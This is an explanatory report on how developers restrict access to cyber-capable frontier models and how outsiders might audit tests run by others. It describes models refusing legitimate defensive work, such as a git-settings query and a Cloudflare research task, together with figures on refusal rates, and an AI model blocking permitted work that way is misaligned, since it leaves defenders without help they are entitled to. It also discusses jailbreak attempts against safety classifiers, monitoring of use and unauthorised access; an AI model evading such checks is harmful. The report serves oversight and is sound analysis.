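# Restricted early access to frontier AI models and the auditing of tests run by third parties

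## The parties to a restricted test and what it means to audit one

A person who cannot use an AI model may still have to judge it from a report on a test they did not run or observe. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, was in that position in May 2026. Someone he does not name in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on curl's source code and sent him the results.

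Under restricted access, a developer lets only chosen or vetted parties use a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards. Since April 2026, developers have restricted some of the models that are best at finding software flaws, because the same skill helps defenders repair programs and attackers break into them. As a result, most of the experts who would normally check claims about these models cannot use them. Some get a delegated run instead, in which an operator (a person or organisation with access) carries out the test for them and hands over the results.

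To audit such a test is to check what the operator and the developer claim about it, usually using records that the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the audit of a leading AI company as verification of its safety and security claims by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". A single run is much smaller than a whole company, but in both cases other people hold most of the evidence the auditor needs.

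### Who knows what

Five parties can take part in a delegated run: the developer, the body that grants access, the operator, the recipient of the report, and the public.

Only the developer knows exactly which model ran, because one product name can cover several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published account of how it tested the model, describes "snapshots" taken at different points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards, except where noted. The developer also has its own unpublished test results. Because customers reach the model through servers run by the developer or a cloud company, whichever company runs the servers may hold logs of what the operator typed.

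The developer often hands out access itself, but for open-source projects Anthropic worked through the Linux Foundation, whose project Alpha-Omega dealt with Stenberg. Whoever hands out access knows who applied, who got in and on what terms, while an operator sees only their own contract and outsiders usually see none. Brundage and colleagues note that developers tend to give assessors non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms rarely become public.

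The operator knows how the run went. They chose the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, a budget and a way to report results. They know how many attempts they made, which candidate findings they threw away, and whether a person steered the model towards a promising file. They may also have the transcript, which records the model's outputs and tool calls step by step, along with its written reasoning if the system keeps it. A recipient who gets only a finished report learns none of this unless the operator describes it.

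Unlike the other parties, the recipient maintains the code, knows it, and can tell a flaw from behaviour that was intended and documented. The public learns what the recipient decides to publish, often weeks later.

One party can have more than one role. When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on other people's operating systems and browsers before announcing it, the company was both developer and operator, and the maintainers of those programs were the recipients. When outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model before launch, they were the operators and Anthropic was a recipient, using their results in its own risk assessment.

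A conventional security audit has a shorter chain of parties. The firm Trail of Bits examined curl in 2022. The first page of its report, *cURL Security Assessment* (López, Michaels and Płatek, 2022), lists who wrote it and the people and organizations it was prepared for, so a reader who doubted the method knew whom to ask.

### The vocabulary of flaws and of access

A software vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a server, read private data or take over a machine. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, and deciding which ones are takes judgement. Anthropic uses "zero-day" to mean a vulnerability that the software's developers did not know about.

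Once maintainers accept a vulnerability, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. CVE-2026-8932, for example, is a fault in how curl compares certain security settings before it reuses a connection. The curl project publishes a summary, the affected versions, and credits for the finder and the developer who wrote the fix with each of its entries. The finder's credit establishes who reported the flaw, but not whether a model found it or which model did.

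A severity rating describes how much harm a flaw could do. Some organisations use a numerical score from 0 to 10, while curl's security team uses words such as low, medium and high. The rating matters when somebody quotes a count of vulnerabilities. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg expected the project to publish at least sixty CVEs that year, far more than ever before, but every vulnerability of the preceding few years had been rated low or medium, and the last one rated high was from October 2023.

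A false positive is a reported flaw that turns out not to be one. Maintainers identify false positives through triage, the work of reproducing a report, deciding whether it is real and rating it. Stenberg described the work that follows when a report survives triage: writing a patch, tracing when the bug entered the code, drafting an advisory, and corresponding with the researcher throughout. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, and he was spending almost all his working time on them. Checking a model's findings one by one would take hours of this kind of work.

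Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately and both sides keep the details secret until a fix is out or a deadline passes. The customary deadline is 90 days. For an auditor this means that the best evidence about a new finding is, for a while, unavailable by design. (The figure also appears in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but there it is a promise to report publicly on the programme within 90 days, which is a different thing.)

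A second set of terms describes how much of a model an evaluator can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
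- White-box access opens the full system, including its internal activations, and lets the evaluator retrain it.

Charnock and colleagues also describe evaluators who get no access before release and have to wait for the commercial product. The recipient of a delegated run on an unreleased model is worse off, since they cannot query the model and have no product to wait for.

### Three questions that readers merge

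Suppose an operator reports that a model, working alone, found a serious flaw in a program. A reader may want to know whether the flaw is real, whether that model produced the finding as described, and whether the result shows what the model can do in general. These questions call for different evidence, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Anthropic's April announcement contains claims of all three types. The company wrote that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Auditors can check whether the flaw is real without access to the model, using the code, a demonstration of the crash, and the judgement of the maintainers, who have since patched it. There was less evidence at the time for Anthropic's larger claim of "thousands"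 of high-severity vulnerabilities. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, pointed out in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that 99 percent of the flaws had not yet been fixed and that Anthropic had not yet reported how many had been validated.

Anthropic also wrote that the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities it described without any human steering. Support for that claim would have to come from evidence about the run, such as the transcript, the harness configuration, the server logs, or a statement signed by the hardware about which software ran on it. A patch in OpenBSD does not support it, because the same patch would exist if an engineer had pointed the model at the right file or if a different model had done the work. For flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the descriptions. These are short fingerprints from which nobody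 can reconstruct the text, but anyone can later check the text against them. The hashes allow Anthropic to prove afterwards that it had a particular description in April, but not who or what wrote it.

One finding, even if it is real and well documented, cannot establish the general claim that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at this work. That claim requires many runs on targets chosen in advance, a count of the failures, and results from other models or human experts on the same targets for comparison. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers can select their best runs for publication, and they want outside evaluators to keep stable access to the same model so that they can repeat the tests. They also apply the terms "false positive" and "false negative" to whole evaluations. In their usage, an evaluation is a false negative if it misses a dangerous capability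 that exists, which can happen even if every finding in it is correct.

A disappointing run is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be weak, the harness may be poor, or the code may have few flaws left to find. Stenberg was unimpressed by his report but acknowledged that Mythos might do much better on other code.

Brundage and colleagues say that public information about AI tests usually leaves out the precise conditions of the test, whether its conclusions generalise, and whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. These omissions all concern how the test was run or the general claim drawn from it. The list does not include whether a reported flaw is real, which outsiders are best placed to settle, at least in open-source software. A report whose findings all check out therefore calls for caution, because readers may also come to trust the parts that outsiders cannot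 verify.

### History: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Developers were withholding models years before any model could find serious software flaws. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, presented GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI released only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported the next day that academic researchers on language had reacted largely with hostility. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

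In May OpenAI described its policy as staged release and partnership-based sharing. Staged release meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time after each step to look for harm. The company's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives the same rationale. Partnership-based sharing meant giving selected outsiders early access to the larger versions. By August four partners had the unreleased full model: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models so that others could copy it, and disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2.

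OpenAI used the partners' results in its final decision. Participants in Cornell's survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller model. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Any researcher could then download the model and repeat the partners' tests, so the restricted tests of 2019 became checkable within nine months.

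That remedy is unavailable when a developer never hands over the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the practice OpenAI had adopted with GPT-3, which approved customers could use over the internet but not download. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with one set of controls on who may use the system and for what, and another to stop users from modifying or copying it. Unlike with a downloaded model, the developer can revoke access and monitor use. Shevlane answered the objection that this concentrates power with developers by saying that they could leave decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. He also held that structured access need not mean secrecy, since a developer could let academics study a private model without handing it over. Structured access can produce a second record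 of every run for an audit, but the developer, whose claims the auditor may want to test, holds that record.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, published a system card of more than 240 pages, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Partners that maintain important software could use it, but only for cybersecurity. This was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not making generally available, and the company said its safety policy had not required the restriction.

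The reactions resembled those of 2019. DeepLearning.AI explicitly compared the case to GPT-2 and saw "elements of a publicity stunt", though it granted that the caution might be justified. The software developer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams a head start justified the delay. People without the model could not properly test either view, and in 2026 they could not expect a full release that would let them repeat the partners' work.

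The complete restriction did not last long. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), in June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. It kept Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), dated 6 October, invites security professionals to apply for access at one of three levels.

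## How developers choose who may use a restricted model

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic went from picking its partners to taking applications from anyone with a paid account. OpenAI had let people apply since February and kept adding levels of access. Both companies approve users, limit what they may do, monitor their traffic and can end the arrangement.

### Selection by invitation: Project Glasswing

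Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

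The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic paid for much of this early testing of its own product with usage credits, promising up to $100 million. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

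Anthropic did not list the new members, but SecurityWeek named several that had announced their membership, including Dragos, Tenable and Hitachi. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access. Without a full list, outsiders cannot check how consistently Anthropic applied its criterion. Organisations also spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

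### The open-source route

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and few of them can lobby an AI company. Anthropic supported them mostly through foundations. In April it donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers who wanted to use the model themselves could apply through another programme, Claude for Open Source.

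It is less clear how Alpha-Omega was supposed to decide who got the model. In its May update, Anthropic described the partnership as helping maintainers process and triage bug reports, and gave no criteria for choosing projects. In curl's case, Stenberg dealt with Alpha-Omega about access but received a report instead.

Anthropic's later support also went largely to intermediaries. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and patch flaws, starting with a small number of large grants. The maintainers of those projects may still receive only the results rather than access to the model. Since October, though, maintainers have also been able to apply for access as individuals.

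### Applications and vetting

OpenAI launched its application scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that in April the company began extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to those at the highest level. In August OpenAI introduced two levels under the name Daybreak.

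Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also began in April, initially with a single level that did not include Mythos models. All three levels introduced in October include them. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level without a new review for the models they already use.

The table lists the current terms of both programmes, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

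| Level | Who may apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
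| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra as well; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it has certain security controls. These controls get stricter with each level of access, and for Red Team Access they include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins.

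Red Team applicants also have to prove their experience. A testing firm can do so with a single item, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent client reference or a redacted report or work contract. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team applications currently take longer.

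Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. In a slightly earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it also considers the laws an organisation operates under, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use, along with the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion gives the company wide discretion and probably favours well-known applicants. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access.

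### Permitted uses, monitoring and withdrawal

Approved users of either programme may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic also prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

The rules on working for other people affect delegated runs. Anthropic treats independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure as internal use, which every approved level covers. An operator who works for a client needs separate approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service. The client receives only finished work that the operator's staff have reviewed, and "never prompts the model or sees its raw output". This rule is for security, since a client who could steer the model would have access without being vetted. But it also keeps the client from seeing the transcript, the most useful record for checking how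 the operator obtained the findings.

OpenAI does not let Daybreak users extend their access to customers. It refers companies that want to do this to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how security companies in that programme build the models into their own products and services.

Both companies monitor use. Anthropic normally requires users of Mythos-class models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. When it introduced this rule in June, it promised to log all human access to the data and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. This complicates audits, because the customary disclosure deadline is 90 days. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the developer may delete its copy of a run two months before the findings become public. Some customers are exempt from retention, so the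 developer may have no copy of their runs at all.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Governments can also interrupt access. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and its public counterpart Fable 5, the White House barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the timeline in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A tester partway through a series of runs would have lost access to the model even if they had followed the terms.

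### From withholding a model to withholding a version

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as a whole, but changed its method with Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

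OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that the version for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks".

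Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber functions first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Under the current terms, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. To get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, users need Red access itself. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so independent researchers normally have to use both models with their standard safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, lets individuals with Defense Access use a Mythos model.

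Outside researchers can now study most of what Fable 5 does without asking permission. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback to the older model, Opus 4.8. Security researchers benefit less, because their requests are the most likely to trigger the classifiers. In Anthropic's own tests, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the hacking tasks. A researcher who ran similar tests on the public version would be measuring the safeguards or Opus 4.8, and would learn very little about Mythos 5.

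### Legitimate work that the safeguards refuse

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched Fable 5, and said it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

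Some refusals affect ordinary work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of the version-control program git. The tool refused on the grounds that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Verification can fix such problems quickly. The safeguards blocked one researcher in the morning, and the Cyber Verification Program approved the researcher that afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026). These are single cases from the spring and cannot be used to estimate how often legitimate work is blocked.

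OpenAI wrote a set of requests for more advanced work, such as chains of exploits and ways around a login check, and counted how often each model complied. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of them with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0 percent.

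Blue made so little difference because OpenAI has two layers of protection. Approval for Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI chose the requests used in the test, and it may well want an ordinary user's model to refuse some of them. A high completion rate also does not mean that the answers were correct. The test still shows that a verified defender at the lower level can be nearly as restricted as a member of the public when the work involves writing exploits.

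Refusals can also make it harder to check someone else's results. Anthropic tells users that they need no special approval to review code, patch known problems or triage security alerts, but that its safeguards may block other work, such as validating an exploit. A maintainer who receives a report from a delegated run and wants Claude's help to reproduce the attack may therefore need to join the programme first.

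### The developers' case

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that restricting access gives defenders a head start, because the companies that maintain widely used software can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI released Astra, with safeguards, three months later, which suggests that Anthropic was right to expect a short lead.

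A head start is useful only if flaws are fixed in time. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It noted that the 90-day disclosure period had barely begun and that its count probably missed some patches. It also reported that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down. In open source, the number of people available to write fixes seems to matter more than the length of the head start.

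The developers also argued that safeguards were not strong enough for a general release, a claim outsiders have had trouble judging. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the "highly robust safeguards" it would need. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The work may have been nearly finished, but neither of Anthropic's posts before the release named a test the safeguards had to pass, so nobody else could tell when the reason for withholding the model would no longer apply.

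Anthropic did publish some evidence with the release. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably can't prevent such methods completely, and aimed to make them take enough time and effort that it could catch them. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes safety depend on continued monitoring as well as on the classifiers.

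Both companies also earn money from selective access. Axios noted that it lets them sell their most capable models while keeping the models from attackers, and Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This commercial motive gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence beyond the companies' own statements, although it does not make the danger less real.

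### How well the restriction held

Restricting a model protects people only if unapproved users are kept out. In April 2026, the month Mythos Preview was announced, people without authorisation used it through a vendor. The programme had only about 50 partners, so keeping the list short was not enough. The developer has to trust its suppliers as well as its chosen users, and every organisation it adds brings more staff and accounts.

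One incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens, partly because outsiders hear only about cases that someone detects and discloses. It weakens any argument that assumes attackers cannot reach a restricted model at all, but not the more modest argument that restriction reduces the number of people who can use a model and makes large-scale misuse easier to notice.

Anthropic's current terms contain measures that could help, such as caps on users and a ban on long-lived access keys. Anthropic's systems enforce some of these measures. The company asks the organisation to attest to others, including background checks and the use of company-controlled devices.

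Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code they own and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They cannot ask it to write an attack. This should be safer than direct access, but it means many more people receive findings from a model they cannot question.

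### Who is left out

Ten days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie criticised the selection in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They accepted that it made sense for the largest software vendors to go first, and thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. But they objected that a private company had decided on its own which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, while the people who depend on the rest had no say.

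They also argued that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source programs and browsers. Models are likely to do worse on medical devices, industrial control systems and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields could make up for the model's weakness with their own expertise. Defenders in that field would need access to do the same, they said, and 50 companies could not supply all the knowledge of the wider research community.

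The argument is plausible, but Schneier and Lie offered no measurements of how Mythos performs on such software. One commenter on the blog thought that software for medical devices and industrial control is usually so insecure that nobody needs a model like Mythos to find its flaws. Another objected that the essay ignored the risks of wider access, such as professors sharing a model with their graduate students. The April incident gives some support to this second objection.

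Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism. The June expansion added healthcare and utilities, as well as Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial control systems. Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access. The US government now takes part in deciding who gets access at the highest level, but hospitals and banks in other countries have no say. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind.

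Schneier on Security also called for independent audits and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Academics still have more difficulty getting access than companies do. A university can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access describe only in-house attack teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. A research group that wants to study how well Mythos writes exploits would have to qualify as one of these. Members who apply as individuals need a paid plan and can get only Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development.

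## What selected testers can and cannot show

The organisations that get access to a restricted model also produce most of the outside evidence about it. Several have published detailed results, some unflattering to the model. But Anthropic chose most of these testers, and the testers chose what to test and publish.

### How selection affects the evidence

Glasswing's partners are mostly large organisations with experienced security teams and heavily studied code. If Schneier and Lie are right about training data, a partner's success with a browser is weak evidence of how the model would perform on more specialised software. A small supplier would also lack the staff to build the tools the partners built around the model.

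Even when testing its own code, a tester chooses which parts the model examines. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses human judgement and automated signals to direct its system to particular files and functions. If those files are riskier than average, the number of bugs per file can't be extrapolated to the whole browser.

Partners also had unusually large budgets, because Anthropic gave them usage credits. More searching finds more bugs with any model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, reports that high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Epoch AI did not attribute the whole increase to the model, since spending on these searches had probably risen sharply at the same time.

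The last choice is whether to publish. If fifty organisations test a model and only the pleased ones write about it, the public gets a favourable picture even if every account is accurate. Anthropic reported in May that most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that together they had found more than ten thousand. That figure includes partners who published nothing, so it is less selective than the blog posts, but outsiders cannot check it. They also do not know whether a partner who found little would be free to publish that.

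Schneier and Lie, writing on Schneier on Security, called what Anthropic released in April a "highlight reel". It included the result that Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two. They wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output.

### Mozilla and Cloudflare

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports the best-known partner result. It announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers found no type of flaw that humans could find and the model could not. They also said an elite human researcher could have found every bug they saw.

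Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) later gave a longer account. Mozilla ran many copies of its harness in parallel on temporary virtual machines and gave each copy a target file. The model looked for a bug in that file, wrote a test case meant to trigger it, and ran the test. Mozilla's staff and software then removed duplicates, rated the remaining findings, and sent them to the engineers responsible for the code.

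Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, but a high rating does not mean that a bug alone would let an attacker take over a user's computer. Mozilla gives a high rating when a bug produces a dangerous type of memory error, and generally does not build an attack to check whether the bug is exploitable. Many of the bugs would also give an attacker only one of the several steps needed for a takeover. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage an attacker can do, and some of the reports describe escapes by an attacker who is assumed to control that process already.

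The total also depends on whether one counts bugs or CVE entries. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff, so just three CVE entries in the public advisories for Firefox 150 cover 316 internally found bugs, including those from Mythos. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found another 111 beyond the 271. Mozilla attributes roughly a third of these 111 to Mythos findings fixed in other releases, a third to other models in the same pipeline, and a third to other techniques. Other models therefore found about 37 bugs and Mythos roughly 300, but Mozilla did not publish how much searching each model did.

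Mozilla collaborates with Anthropic and has an interest in showing that its browser is getting safer. But its engineers had little reason to accept false bug reports, because they had to fix every bug themselves. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla also made twelve of the bug reports public months earlier than usual, though it admitted that its choice of the twelve was somewhat arbitrary.

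Cloudflare's case offers less to examine. According to Anthropic's May update, the company, which runs network and security services, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, with a false-positive rate that Cloudflare's team considers better than human testers'. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), is mostly about method and includes none of these figures.

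Cloudflare ran the model on more than fifty of its code repositories. It estimates that a single agent session can usefully cover about a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository, so it built a harness to divide the work. One agent maps the code, then about fifty others search at the same time, each for one type of attack in one area. A separate agent, with a different prompt, tries to disprove each finding. Later stages merge duplicates and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Any count of flaws from this process measures the model and the harness together.

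Cloudflare also ran other leading models in the same harness. These models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use them. Cloudflare regarded Mythos as a different kind of tool and chose not to benchmark it against the others, so readers do not know how many of the bugs the other models found.

Mythos sometimes refused legitimate work, even though Cloudflare had a version without the extra safeguards of public models. In one case it declined to research a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. A tester who counts only finished findings would record such a refusal as a search that found nothing. Cloudflare also sells the kind of layered defence that its post recommends.

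### Firefox 150 against Firefox 148

Anthropic summarised Mozilla's result as more than ten times the number of vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. The arithmetic is right, since Mozilla's 271 is about twelve times the earlier 22, but other things besides the model changed between the two releases.

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of Mythos Preview |
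| Source of the findings | Anthropic sent them to Mozilla | Mozilla's own pipeline |
| Harness | Used before Mozilla built its own | Built on Mozilla's existing testing systems and refined over several weeks |
| Code searched | Firefox before the 22 fixes | Later code that included those fixes |
| Bugs fixed | 22 | 271 |

The first search lasted two weeks, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Mozilla has not said how long the second search ran or how much computing it used. It attributes the change in its results to more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but does not say how much each contributed.

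To credit the model with the difference, Mozilla would have to hold the following constant:

- the version of Firefox, with the same known bugs left in place, and the list of files to search;
- the harness, including its prompts, its tools and the parts of the browser that the model may modify;
- the budget, whether in money, tokens or attempts, and the number of repeated runs;
- the rules for confirming a bug, merging duplicates and rating severity, applied by people who do not know which model found it;
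- the period over which bugs count, since Mozilla fixed some Mythos findings in other releases.

Mozilla could do most of this with its existing tools. It describes swapping one model for another as trivial once the pipeline exists. It could run Opus 4.6 through the April pipeline on a copy of Firefox from before either search, then do the same with Mythos. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus found 150 bugs and Mythos found 271. Most of the twelvefold increase would have come from the harness and the extra effort, and the better model would have slightly less than doubled the number of bugs found.

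The uncontrolled comparison could also understate Mythos's contribution. Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox first, with Anthropic's tools and then with Mozilla's, and Mozilla had fixed many of the easier bugs by the time Mythos started.

### XBOW and the choice of budget

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's live systems. It tested Mythos on a benchmark it had already used to compare other models. Ziegler (2026) explains in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that the company builds the benchmark from open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities, frozen at the vulnerable version. A model gets 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if the system finds a validated way to exploit the flaw. Because XBOW knows where the flaws are, it can count the ones a model misses. Mozilla and Cloudflare cannot do this, since nobody knows how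 many flaws remain in their code.

Mythos missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when both models could read the source code. These figures are relative, so if Opus had missed 40 out of 100 vulnerabilities, for example, 42 percent fewer would mean Mythos missed about 23.

How Mythos compares with other models depends on what the test limits. With a fixed number of actions, it was well ahead of Opus 4.6 but less clearly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its lead was much larger when Ziegler fixed the number of output tokens and expressed the results as odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Odds make differences between high success rates look larger, since 90 percent becomes 9 to 1 and 95 percent becomes 19 to 1. With a fixed amount of money, the lead disappeared. On XBOW's benchmarks, running another model for longer gave more accuracy at lower cost.

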